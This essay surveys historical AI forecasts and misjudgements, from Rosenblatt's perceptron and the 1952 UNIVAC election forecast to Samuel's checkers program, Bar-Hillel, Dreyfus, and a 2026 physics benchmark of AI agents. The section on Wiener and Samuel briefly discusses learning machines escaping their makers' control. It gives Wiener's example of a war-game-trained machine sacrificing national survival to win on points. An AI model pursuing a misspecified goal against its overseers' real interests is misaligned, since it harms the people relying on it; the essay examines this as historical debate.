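Minsky and Papert proved theorems about networks with one layer of adjustable weights but wrote very little about networks with several. In a short passage on the latter, they reported their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to find out whether they were right. Olazaran shows that people usually took the book as proof that neural networks were not worth pursuing. Minsky and Papert had clearly labelled their view of multilayer networks as a guess, but that qualification was dropped, just as "in principle" had been dropped from Rosenblatt's forecast.

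### How the guess became a verdict

Olazaran's explanation is that by 1969 hardly anyone was left to argue. He interviewed many of the people involved and found that Minsky's objections had been circulating for about ten years and that the field was already in trouble by the mid-1960s. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and moved on to a mobile robot called Shakey. Widrow applied his methods to antennas and telephone systems, with much more success. Rosenblatt carried on but couldn't get a large grant. A former Navy official told Olazaran that the Office of Naval Research could offer $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could spend millions, and Rosenblatt wasn't promising the practical results ARPA wanted. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

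On this account, which seems right, the book completed the decline of neural networks but did not start it. Olazaran goes further and argues that the technical evidence was never compelling in itself, since each side could always interpret it differently. This is too strong for the theorems, because a single layer cannot compute exclusive or, however anyone interprets the result. But Olazaran's argument does fit the generalization from one layer to all neural networks, for which there was no proof.

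He also rejects the popular story that Rosenblatt brought the reaction on himself by overselling. Rosenblatt admitted the perceptron's weaknesses in print, including its inability to recognize shape, years before *Perceptrons* came out. And exaggerated publicity didn't always hurt. In 1970 a Life magazine article about Shakey quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Charles Rosen of the Shakey group told Olazaran the article contained "a lot of rubbish" but brought them plenty of notoriety, and Olazaran suspects it helped them get money. Robotics still lost much of its funding later in the 1970s.

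In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a practical way to train networks with several layers, extending Widrow's rule. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so they could calculate how a small change in any weight, including one in the middle of the network, would affect the output error. By the end of the decade researchers at Bell Labs were training networks to read handwritten ZIP codes. Smithsonian magazine credits the later advances largely to graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at once, and to the huge amount of training material online.

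Systems descended from the perceptron now recognise faces, take spoken commands and translate speech, as Rosenblatt hoped. Dobson and Mosteirin describe today's language models as "at their core the same technologies" that he developed. The models are certainly descended from his work, but this description gives too much credit to the 1958 machine, which had only one layer of adjustable weights and no good method for training more. Without more layers and a way to train them, it could never have done what the newspapers promised. The people who dismissed neural networks were also wrong, because the approach eventually worked. Still, anyone who invested in 1958 because Rosenblatt said the next stage was "two years or ten years" away would have waited a very long time for a product.

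### Four predictions with a deadline

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell belonged to the rival school of AI, which wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. They had built a program that could prove theorems in logic. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email to a philosopher, Simon confirms that they made their predictions at a meeting of operations researchers in 1957 and published them in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the text. All four predictions had a ten-year limit, so the deadline was 1967, or 1968 counting from publication.

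| Prediction | Position after ten years | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Missed. Programs played like amateurs | In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Missed | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996. AI systems proved much more famous open problems in 2026 |
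| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Missed, as far as critics' general opinion went | No agreed date. In 1997 an audience in Oregon mistook a computer's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Missed for "most" | Psychologists widely adopted the language of information processing, but most theories are still not programs |

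The chess prediction is the easiest to check, and it came true 30 years late. No computer has ever held the official title, but Simon and Newell had allowed for that. Deep Blue won largely by using special chips to examine around 200 million positions a second, whereas Simon and Newell had hoped to win with programs that looked at a few promising moves, as people do.

The mathematics prediction is harder to judge because computers helped with important proofs long before they found any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map. They had worked out the strategy themselves, so the proof doesn't count as the computer's. A computer found the Robbins proof itself, but the question was sixty years old and interested few people outside its field. The proofs of 2026 meet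 any reasonable standard of importance, but they came almost sixty years after the deadline, and a strict judge could still object that people had posed the questions.

Simon and Newell had thin evidence for the music prediction. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois had composed some music, which they believed used Palestrina's counterpoint, and a "competent judge" had told them that it was aesthetically interesting. The prediction also has no clear test, because they didn't specify how many critics must agree or whether the critics may know that a computer wrote the piece. The Oregon audience didn't know, and the program had built its piece by analysing and recombining Bach's works.

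The psychology prediction has a different weakness. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give its full wording, which also allowed for "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", so a generous reader could count almost any theory that describes memory as storage and retrieval as fulfilling it.

In 1958 the mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the speech for its claims about the present. Simon and Newell had said there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create". Bellman thought it irresponsible to use such words about machines without carefully defining them. Simon and Newell stood by their wording. Bellman's complaint was justified, for the same reason as Hartree's objection to "electronic brain". But the forecasts were better made than Rosenblatt's, because they had a date and most could be checked.

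### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a forecast with a much shorter deadline. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The six-month deadline fell in September 2025.

In October 2025, Amodei said that the 90% forecast had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, though unevenly across teams. If so, his timing was about right for his own company, which is impressive given that many programmers had found the forecast absurd.

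But he had forecast the share of "the code" without saying whose. Anthropic sells AI models that write software, and its engineers are among the first to use each new one, so they are an unusually poor sample of programmers. Even Google, another leading AI developer, reported a share only somewhat above 30% in April 2025. Banks, hospitals, carmakers and small firms also write code, and many of them adopt new tools slowly. If he meant all code, his forecast of 90% by September 2025 was too early.

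Readers can also easily mistake the percentage, which counts lines of code, for a share of the work. Amodei said in the same talk that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions. An engineer may spend a morning deciding what to build and an afternoon finding out why the code doesn't work, even if a model wrote nearly all of its thousand lines in a few minutes.

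His twelve-month forecast is harder to judge because he said only that we "may" be in a world where AI writes essentially all of the code. A headline that left out "may" would have made the prediction much bolder.

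## Correct output disbelieved: the election forecast of 1952

Rosenblatt, Simon and Newell expected too much of their machines. On the night of November 4, 1952, the team running a UNIVAC computer for CBS television made the opposite mistake. With only a small part of the vote counted, the computer forecast a landslide for the Republican, Dwight Eisenhower, over the Democrat, Adlai Stevenson. The team thought the forecast must be wrong and altered the calculation, but Eisenhower did win by a landslide.

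In *Battle of the Brains*, Chinoy (2010) found that several reporters did better on election night than the forecasts UNIVAC's team put on the air. He used recordings of the original broadcasts and the papers of people who took part to check the popular story that the machine predicted the result before any human did, and found that events were much messier.

### How the forecast worked

For generations, reporters had compared early returns with results from past elections. Remington Rand, which by then owned the UNIVAC business, wanted to do it by computer. On October 7 it hired Max Woodbury, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, "for a few days". Three weeks later he had eight people working 60-hour weeks on hand-operated calculators, and he finished his formulas only eight days before the election. In the final week the programmers worked 90 to 120 hours each.

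CBS supplied hourly returns for each state from 1944 and 1948, and the team also used state results going back to 1928. For a state that had begun counting, the method in simplified form was

forecast share = w × (share suggested by tonight's returns) + (1 − w) × (share expected from past elections)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that grew as more votes came in. This was no help with states that had reported nothing. Sidney Alexander, an economic adviser to CBS, suggested measuring how far the reporting states had moved from their expected results, and applying the same swing to the others.

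The swing strongly affected the forecast because the winner of a state takes all its electoral votes. Suppose past elections suggest 46% for Eisenhower in a state that hasn't started counting, and he is running 6 points above expectation elsewhere. The forecast is then 52%, which gives him all the state's electoral votes. Halving the swing lowers the forecast to 49%, which gives him none. One adjustment can change the predicted winner in many states at once.

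The team took more care to catch typing errors. Operators entered each figure three times, and the team compared the versions. The team also looked for impossible numbers, such as more precincts than a state had, or a total lower than the one an hour earlier.

### The night on CBS

CBS had advertised UNIVAC as an "electronic brain", but the console in its New York studio was a dummy with Christmas-tree flashers behind the lights. The working computer was at the factory in Philadelphia. At about 8:20 p.m. the reporter Charles Collingwood introduced it as an experiment and said that any wrong answer would be the fault of people, not the machine. He asked it for a forecast and got none. An hour later he still had no forecast, so he interviewed one of the first radio announcers instead.

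| Time | Electoral votes for Eisenhower | Electoral votes for Stevenson | Odds on Eisenhower | Broadcast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably after 9 p.m. | 438 | 93 | 100 to 1 or better | No |
| About 10:30 p.m. | 314 | 217 | 3 to 1 | Yes |
| About 11:30 p.m. | 270 | 261 | 8 to 7 | Yes |
| About 11:45 p.m. | 424 | 107 | 100 to 1 | Yes |
| Actual result | 442 | 89 | | |

The first forecast almost certainly came later than 8:30 p.m., the time most accounts give. It used 3,398,745 votes, according to surviving copies of the printout. CBS was showing only about 1.2 million votes at 8:30 and did not pass 3 million until shortly before 9:15. Remington Rand's own report exists in two nearly identical versions, one giving the time as 8:30 and the other as 9:15.

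Arthur Draper, a Remington Rand executive, conferred with Woodbury and the others. They searched for a programming error and found none. They then weakened the part of the program that applied the swing to areas without returns. At 10:30 Draper read out a forecast of a comfortable but unremarkable win for Eisenhower.

The 11:30 forecast was much worse. It gave each man 24 states and Stevenson more votes overall, while the real count favored Eisenhower almost everywhere. Somebody in the studio said "Aw, come on!", and Collingwood joked that UNIVAC was beginning to act like a pollster. A few minutes later Edward R. Murrow, the network's best-known journalist, told viewers it was reasonably certain that the election was over. Walter Cronkite, the anchor, read out UNIVAC's new odds of 100 to 1 only after Murrow had spoken.

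The participants disagree about what caused the near tie. Most blamed the altered formula. Sig Mickelson, who ran television news at CBS, later wrote that somebody had also added an extra zero to Stevenson's total in New York. Their accounts also conflict with the broadcast, so it is impossible to say how much each mistake contributed.

At about 12:30 a.m., Collingwood asked Draper on air what had gone wrong. Draper revealed the first forecast and said, "We just plain didn't believe it."

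### How good was the withheld forecast?

UNIVAC's forecast missed Eisenhower's electoral total by only four votes, the figure that later accounts celebrate, but it was less accurate state by state. It gave Stevenson five states with 93 electoral votes, and he won nine states with 89. Because his total was below 93, he must have lost at least one of the five forecast states and won at least five that UNIVAC had given to Eisenhower. The forecast therefore got at least six states wrong, and the errors nearly cancelled out in the electoral total.

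UNIVAC's forecast also gave Eisenhower about 33 million votes to Stevenson's 19 million, a lead of 14 million, which was about twice his real lead. The forecast was right about the landslide, which mattered most, but its nearly perfect electoral total owed a good deal to luck.

### What the reporters could already see

At 7:40 p.m. the Hartford Courant announced that Eisenhower had carried Connecticut, which both parties were watching closely. Cronkite went on air at 8 and within about 15 minutes was pointing out Eisenhower's surprising lead in South Carolina, which normally voted Democratic. At 8:35 the opinion analyst Samuel Lubell asked on CBS radio whether UNIVAC had reported yet. When told it hadn't, he said he was ahead of it and predicted that Eisenhower would break the Democrats' hold on the South.

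H. V. Kaltenborn predicted on NBC television at about 9:35 that Eisenhower would win. He had more reason than most to be careful, because he had embarrassed himself in 1948 by expecting Thomas Dewey to beat Harry Truman.

Others were slower. The pollster Elmo Roper was still warning NBC viewers about "big question marks" after midnight, and Cronkite hedged for hours. The early calls were mostly about particular states or who would win, and didn't estimate the size of the victory as UNIVAC did. If the team had released its first forecast immediately, viewers would probably have had it only minutes before Kaltenborn's prediction, and no earlier than some other reporters' calls.

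It's also uncertain whether anyone at CBS rejected the forecast. None of the Philadelphia team's accounts mentions telling the network about it. Mickelson wrote in 1972 that CBS news executives hadn't known UNIVAC had made a run. But a 1999 news article said, without giving a source, that Mickelson had decided against using the odds. Collingwood's repeated requests on air suggest that he, at least, didn't know. Chinoy found no document that settles the question.

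Later versions of the story are much more certain. Shih (2024), in *The Dawn of Election Night Computer Forecasting*, quotes Chinoy on the "cartoon-like version" that returns every four years, in which CBS refused to believe its computer and the humans were wrong.

### The other computer

NBC also had a computer, the Monrobot, made by the Monroe Calculating Machine Company. It was about the size of a desk, so NBC could put it in the studio. The engineer who looked after it remembered that bits of solder fell into its magnetic memory when his colleagues closed it up for the move, and that it never worked quite right afterward. Chinoy could not establish what method its operators used.

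At about 10:05 p.m., with five million votes counted, NBC reported the Monrobot's first result, odds of 6 to 5 on Eisenhower. This was 25 minutes before UNIVAC's first forecast aired. The odds were very cautious, given that Kaltenborn had predicted an Eisenhower win on the same channel half an hour earlier. Shortly after midnight, when little doubt remained about the winner, they had risen only to 3 to 1.

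More people may well have seen the Monrobot on NBC than UNIVAC on CBS, because NBC had higher ratings in a survey of ten cities. But accounts of election night soon left the Monrobot out. Berkeley, who wrote *Giant Brains*, co-wrote an article about both computers in January 1953. When he described election night in a book three years later, he covered only UNIVAC.

### From embarrassment to legend

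The reviews were mixed. Alistair Cooke wrote in the Manchester Guardian that UNIVAC had been "a couple of hours ahead of everything that walks and talks", which was false. The Washington Post's television writer thought both computers were at the kindergarten stage with election returns. The Philadelphia Inquirer's critic mocked the Monrobot for a forecast UNIVAC had made.

Variety concluded from the broadcasts that the machine "will never take the place of the human". Its reviewer was right that neither computer could explain why people had voted as they did, but one badly managed night was no evidence about what computers would never do.

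CBS used UNIVAC again at the next elections, in 1954, but NBC used no computer and promoted a veteran Washington reporter as its "improvement on election computers". WRVO (2012), a public radio station, quotes Chinoy as saying it was "by no means a done deal" that newsrooms would use computers at all.

Remington Rand did much better out of the affair than its staff had feared that night. Draper had said on air that all the troubles were human, and the Associated Press reported his confession at once. A week later the company gave out a fuller account, and a Florida newspaper published an editorial headed "A Machine Makes a Monkey Out of Man". In January 1953 Draper told a meeting of electrical engineers that his colleagues had doubted UNIVAC on five important occasions, and that it had been right every time. His moral was "Don't THINK, let UNIVAC Do It For You!" (THINK was the motto of IBM,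 the company's main rival.)

Phillip Vincent, another member of the team, admitted in 1956 that withholding the forecast had been lucky. He thought it would have earned a few lines in the next day's newspapers if they had released it. The public confession that they had withheld it made UNIVAC "almost a household word".

Draper's account was true of the first forecast, but it made UNIVAC look far more reliable than it had been. After midnight, UNIVAC was still forecasting a Stevenson win in Massachusetts, which three local newspapers had already called for Eisenhower. Remington Rand later found that the Massachusetts figures entered into the computer had been wrong all night, despite the triple typing and other checks. Draper could fairly have called this human error too, but if every wrong forecast is the staff's fault, no forecast can count against the machine. People also wrote the formulas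 that produced the correct forecast, so Woodbury and the programmers deserve the credit for it.

After the team had underestimated its own program for a few hours, the company's publicity about the incident encouraged people to overestimate computers for years.

### Was it unreasonable to hold the forecast back?

After the election, Draper explained why he had doubted the forecast. People had expected a close race. The forecast was based on less than 6% of the eventual vote, gave Eisenhower southern states that had barely begun to report, and was stated with a certainty he found incomprehensible. Woodbury and a colleague, Herbert Mitchell, added that everyone was exhausted and that they had never had time to test the whole procedure on an earlier election.

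Most of these were good reasons to hesitate. The Massachusetts figures show that bad data could get past the checks. The team was also right to distrust the odds, because hourly returns from two past elections are far too little evidence for a reliable estimate of 100 to 1. The expectation of a close race was a weaker reason. The final polls had Eisenhower ahead, and everybody in the room knew the polls had been badly wrong in 1948.

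A short delay was therefore reasonable, but changing the swing was not. The team had no evidence that the swing was wrong except that they found the result hard to believe. They then let CBS present the altered forecasts as UNIVAC's, so viewers did not know about the change.

Several checks could have helped to tell a real landslide from a fault:

- Before the election, the team could have fitted the formulas to earlier years and tried them on the early returns from 1948. This was the test they had no time for.
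- On the night, they could have left out one state at a time. If a single mistyped total had caused the landslide, the forecast would have changed sharply without that state. The program ran in about five minutes, so they could have tried the most influential states within half an hour.
- They could have run the unchanged program on the next batch of returns, to see whether the landslide persisted.
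- They could have compared the forecast with results that had never passed through the computer. Truman had carried Bridgeport, Connecticut, by 7,000 votes in 1948, and Eisenhower had now carried it by three. No typing error in Philadelphia could have caused that.

Leaving out states would have exposed bad data but not a bad formula, so comparing the forecast with outside results was the most useful check available that night. Chinoy finds that the team compared it with their own expectations, when they could have compared it with the incoming news. CBS had sent a camera crew to the factory but no correspondent, and a telephone call to an experienced political reporter might have saved the forecast.

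### When the answer key is wrong

Physicists faced a similar problem in 2026 and handled it better. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, for example to write and run programs. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

Specialists supplied the problems, often by changing the conditions of a calculation they had already published. One problem was a calculation related to black holes, moved from five dimensions to four. An agent had to find or remember the method, adapt the equations, solve them numerically and report a number, all without hints. When the natural answer was a formula, the team asked for its value in a particular case, so that marking didn't depend on how an agent wrote the formula. Each agent had one attempt at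 every problem with web search and one without, normally with a limit of eight hours.

| Agent's model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 a problem on average. The score covers calculations that somebody has already chosen and stated precisely. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems.

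GPT-6 Astra's score was lower at first, because the team had marked several more of its answers wrong. They took these problems back to the specialists, who found and corrected subtle mistakes in their own solutions. The model's answer was right in every case. The paper doesn't give the number of corrections. If there were four, the original score would have been 45 out of 50 rather than 49, and anyone who relied on it would have thought the model failed five times as often as it did.

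Errors in answer keys matter more as models improve. If 8% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 92%, the same as a model that fails 8% of the problems under a perfect key. Chandra and colleagues report higher scores than some other physics benchmarks do, although they judged their problems to be harder on average. They point to recent work suggesting that some of those benchmarks contain marking errors.

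In both cases, experts mistook a correct result for an error. The physicists rechecked the solutions they were comparing it with, whereas the UNIVAC team altered the program. But the physicists had an easier job, since they could redo a calculation at once, while nobody could confirm an election forecast until more votes came in.

Rechecking only the disagreements misses any mistake that the model and the specialist share. Two independent attempts would rarely arrive at the same wrong number, but some specialists had used AI tools on their solutions, so the attempts weren't always independent.

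The results also don't support Draper's advice to let the machine do the thinking. Even with web search, DeepSeek's model failed on 23 of the 50 problems. The Gemini and GLM models used the five-dimensional formulas for the four-dimensional problem, a mistake an expert could have spotted. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra itself wrongly rejected two problems as impossible.

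## Present limits taken as permanent: "it only does what it is told"

A computer does only what its program tells it to do. Since long before UNIVAC, many people have concluded from this that a computer can't surprise its programmers or beat them at anything that takes thought. By 1959 a checkers program had shown that this conclusion was wrong, but the argument survived, partly because IBM found it useful.

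### From Lovelace to the "quick moron"

Ada Lovelace gave the argument its classic form in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To warn readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

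She was right that a program and its data together determine each step, but the programmer may not know what the result will be. Someone who writes a short program to look for large prime numbers has specified everything the computer will do, yet still has to run it to find out which numbers are prime. A program can also do a task better than its programmer could.

In a BBC talk of 1951, Hartree told listeners that a computer carried out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking", and that a person had to work out even the instructions for changing other instructions. Jones takes this to imply that one might grant a computer some independence if it did something unforeseeable. Turing took up that point in the same series and disagreed with Hartree.

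IBM had a commercial reason to prefer Hartree's view. In *The Brain Builders*, a 1955 Time cover story, the company's president, Thomas J. Watson Jr., hoped to mechanise the repetitive "thought" of everyday business so that people could concentrate on creative thought, which the article said the machine could not do. Over the next few years, IBM employees wrote programs that played checkers and chess and proved geometry theorems, and newspapers and magazines reported on their work.

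According to Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, quoted in NCCU's *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, stockholders then asked Watson why IBM was wasting money on games, and sales executives feared that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy. The executives ran a campaign describing the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron", and Lovelace's sentence became a kind of slogan. IT History Society's *Nathan Rochester* adds that an internal report of about 1960 recommended ending broad support for AI, and that IBM then aggressively spread the message that computers could only do what they were told.

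IBM also used films. It partly sponsored *Desk Set*, a Hollywood comedy in which suspicious librarians learn that a computer engineer only wants to make their work easier (Ensmenger, 2010). For the 1958 Brussels exposition, the designers Charles and Ray Eames made a film for IBM that presented data processors as tools for large calculations, according to Schuldenfrei.

The sales executives' worry was reasonable. Yood, whose research Penn State describes, thinks the "giant brain" image was perhaps the biggest reason computers were slow to reach their potential in business. But IBM's policy was less consistent than the story suggests. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Watson arranged for shareholders to see the checkers program in 1956 and correctly predicted that it would raise the share price by fifteen points. IBM publicised the program again in 1962, when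 it was supposedly telling everyone that computers were morons.

The slogan fairly described the payroll machines that most customers were buying. Writers went wrong when they applied it to machines in general. Burck (1964), in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, wrote that a researcher had to painstakingly teach a machine how to be original, so its performance depended on "the intelligence or even genius of its preceptor".

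### The Soviet campaign of 1950

Soviet writers came to dismiss "thinking machines" for political reasons. History News Network's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* traces the campaign against them to Time's cover of January 1950, which showed the Harvard Mark III and carried the question of whether man could build a superman. That May, Boris Agapov, science editor of the Literary Gazette, mocked the capitalist's "sweet dream" of replacing class-conscious workers and soldiers with obedient robots.

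Agapov's main target was Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Agapov had not read Wiener's book and seems to have learned everything he knew about it from Time. Other writers took Agapov's article as an official signal. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii, drawing mostly on Agapov, called cybernetics a "modish pseudo-theory". Libraries withdrew Wiener's book, which made it hard for anyone to check these claims against it.

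The Soviet critics were attacking an American magazine's exaggeration, but they overcorrected. Agapov even ridiculed using computers to process economic information, which became one of their most common uses.

Historians disagree about how much damage the campaign did. It is a popular explanation for the Soviet Union's later lag in computing, but Loren Graham thought that there were only a few hostile articles and that their effect was limited. Slava Gerovitch, who has written the fullest history of Soviet cybernetics, found that the military's need for calculation protected the engineers. Sergei Lebedev's first computer began regular work in Kyiv in 1951, while the attacks were still appearing. But Gerovitch also found that specialists presented computers as mere calculators and avoided comparing them with minds, which discouraged other uses for several years. His account seems to fit the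 evidence best.

### How a checkers program outplayed its author

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, studied machine learning in his spare time. He chose checkers, called draughts in Britain, because its simple rules let him concentrate on the learning. Nobody could program a computer to play it by checking every possibility, since a full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), explained what his program did instead:

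- It listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It normally looked at least three moves ahead, and went further when a capture was pending, up to a maximum of 20.
- It gave each position at the end of a line of play a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x compared the two sides on one feature, such as freedom to move, and each w was the weight of that feature. A separate term counted pieces.
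- It worked backwards from those scores, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program.

Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +10 and −6, and another allows replies that lead to +3 and +1. The program chooses the second move because that move guarantees at least +1, while the first would probably end in −6.

The program learned by changing the weights. It compared the score it had given a position at its previous turn with the score it now got by looking ahead. If a position had first scored +4 and the look-ahead gave +12, the first score was probably too low, so features that had raised it deserved more weight and features that had lowered it deserved less. Samuel had the program set the weights from a running record of how often each feature had pointed in the right direction, so that no single comparison changed them much.

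Samuel's program also chose its features from a list of 38 that he supplied. It used 16 at a time and regularly swapped the least useful for one from the reserve. For practice, it played against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game. If the learning version won, the copy received its weights. If the learning version lost three times, the program drastically changed that version's weights in case it had got stuck.

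Samuel reported that a computer could learn to beat its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of play. The program did what he told it to do, since his rules determined every change to its weights, but he couldn't have written down the final weights himself. He admitted that he couldn't define some of the ideas experts seemed to use and that he had found some useful features more or less by accident.

He did set the goal. If he had reversed the sign of the term for pieces, practice would have made the program better at losing its pieces.

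Beating Samuel was also a modest achievement. He described another version of the program, which memorised 53,000 positions instead of adjusting weights, as a better-than-average novice but "definitely not" an expert.

### One win over Robert Nealey

In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind checkers player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's Research News called him a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist whose account the University of Alberta reprints, found that Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966 and had not played in any of the major national events. Nealey called himself a master, but his results never supported that claim.

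Schaeffer also checked the moves with Chinook, his own, much stronger program. The game was heading for a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he took his last guard off the back row and gave the computer a free king. Nine moves later, the computer lost its advantage with a move praised in Samuel's notes as a master stroke. Nealey missed his chance to draw, and afterwards wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending.

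Nealey and the program played again by post the next year. Nealey won one of the six games and drew the other five, a respectable result for the program. In 1966 IBM sponsored the world championship match on condition that both players also face the computer, which lost all eight games.

Those results got much less attention than the win. Richard Bellman, who had scolded Simon and Newell for loose talk about thinking machines, predicted in 1965 that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. By the late 1970s magazines were reporting that computers were unbeatable at it. In 1992 a Canadian official, explaining to Schaeffer why his funding application had failed, asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years before. It wasn't solved until 2007, when Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

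IBM was slow to drop the exaggeration. *AI at IBM Research* (Apte, Morgenstern and Hong, 2000) still said the program played well enough to beat human experts. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls Nealey a "self-described" master and says the program's later record was mixed. Samuel's 1959 result, which didn't depend on Nealey, was always the better evidence that a program can outplay its author.

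### Wiener and Samuel in Science

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960), Wiener used Samuel's result to attack the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought the belief dangerous because people inferred from it that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

His argument was mainly about speed. People may eventually understand any machine, but a fast one can finish its task before they work out what it is doing. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Unsold bottles could bankrupt the owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival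 to win on points.

In his September reply, extracted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel insisted that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, faults aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel was right about his own program, whose goal he had fixed in advance. But this doesn't answer Wiener's example of a factory machine that bankrupts its owner by doing exactly what he asked, because that machine needs no will. And if "nothing comes out" refers to skill as well as purpose, Samuel's own paper contradicts it, because the program ended up with weights he had not put in and played better than he did.

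Wiener overreached too when he wrote that learning machines "most definitely escape" the completely effective control of their makers. Samuel could no longer predict or beat his program, but he could still interrupt it, change its settings or restore an earlier version by hand. Wiener also wrote that chess programs played a fair amateur game, while Samuel, four years later, thought none played much better than an advanced novice.

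Samuel explained his view more fully to Burck for the Fortune article. He said the program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, not by knowing anything a person couldn't know. He expected that within twenty years or so businessmen might discuss tasks with computers almost as they did with employees. Computers did develop in that direction, but more slowly than he predicted. He also believed that people would have to understand thinking better before each advance, which would keep them ahead of the machines. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

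That premise has failed, because engineers trained frontier models without first working out how people reason. They understand the training procedure but still can't fully explain how a model reaches its answers. Wiener's worry that machines would exceed their makers' understanding describes this situation much better than Samuel's reassurance.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist, had organised the 1952 MIT conference that converted Dostert to machine translation. By 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. He supported this with a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds that "the box was in the pen".

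A reader knows at once that "pen" in "the box was in the pen" means a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. The grammar and the neighbouring words don't help. Garvin could have added a code to "box" that selected the playpen, but that code would have chosen the wrong meaning in "the pen was in the box". Bar-Hillel concluded that no existing or imaginable program could make the right choice.

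Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving a translation machine an encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know too many facts to list and can work out countless others when needed, such as whether one object fits into another.

He was right about the programs of 1960, and he identified the problem far better than the reporters who thought the Georgetown machine only needed more words. He was also right that nobody would solve it by typing in facts one at a time. His mistake was to assume that the methods he could imagine in 1960 were the only "imaginable" ones. Language models learn the usual sizes of boxes and pens, among many other things, from the text they train on, and they translate his sentence correctly.

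His practical advice, that machines and human editors should share the work, was good for decades. Anyone who followed it in 1960 would have wasted much less money than someone who believed Dostert.

### Dreyfus loses at chess

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, compared AI to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He described the same pattern of early success, bold forecasts and then stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He argued that researchers treated the first success as a step towards the goal, when it might have been like climbing a tree to reach the moon.

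Dreyfus explained the stagnation by listing things people do that programs did not. A good chess player notices at the edge of attention that one part of the board matters, and only then starts to calculate, instead of considering thousands of moves. People tell the essential from the accidental without trying every possibility, and they tolerate ambiguity until the context settles it. He thought digital computers could do well at simple, well-defined tasks. For the rest, he expected progress to require an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing model was the human brain.

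Dreyfus's account of the field was mostly accurate. Simon's ten-year deadline was close, and programs still played poor chess. Dreyfus mentioned that a ten-year-old had beaten one. In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. A newsletter for AI researchers mocked him by noting that a ten-year-old could beat the machine, but the machine could beat Dreyfus.

Dreyfus replied that he had described what programs could do in 1965 and had never said that a computer couldn't play chess. That was fair, and a weak amateur's loss to a program proves little about philosophy. But the game showed how quickly a description of present programs goes out of date, and his readers had good reason to expect slower progress.

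Seymour Papert, who would soon publish "Perceptrons" with Minsky, answered Dreyfus at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). The dispute was so bitter that one chapter, on whether Simon had misled people about his forecasts, is titled "Liars?". *Imagining the thinking machine* argues that critics in such disputes helped keep the idea of a thinking machine alive, because controversy brought it attention and magazine space.

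Dreyfus was probably right about how experts play chess, but he wrongly supposed that a machine would have to play the same way to play well. Deep Blue later won through sheer search. He was right that lists of rules would not be enough for language and perception. He expected a different sort of computer to succeed there, but neural networks, a different sort of program, did.

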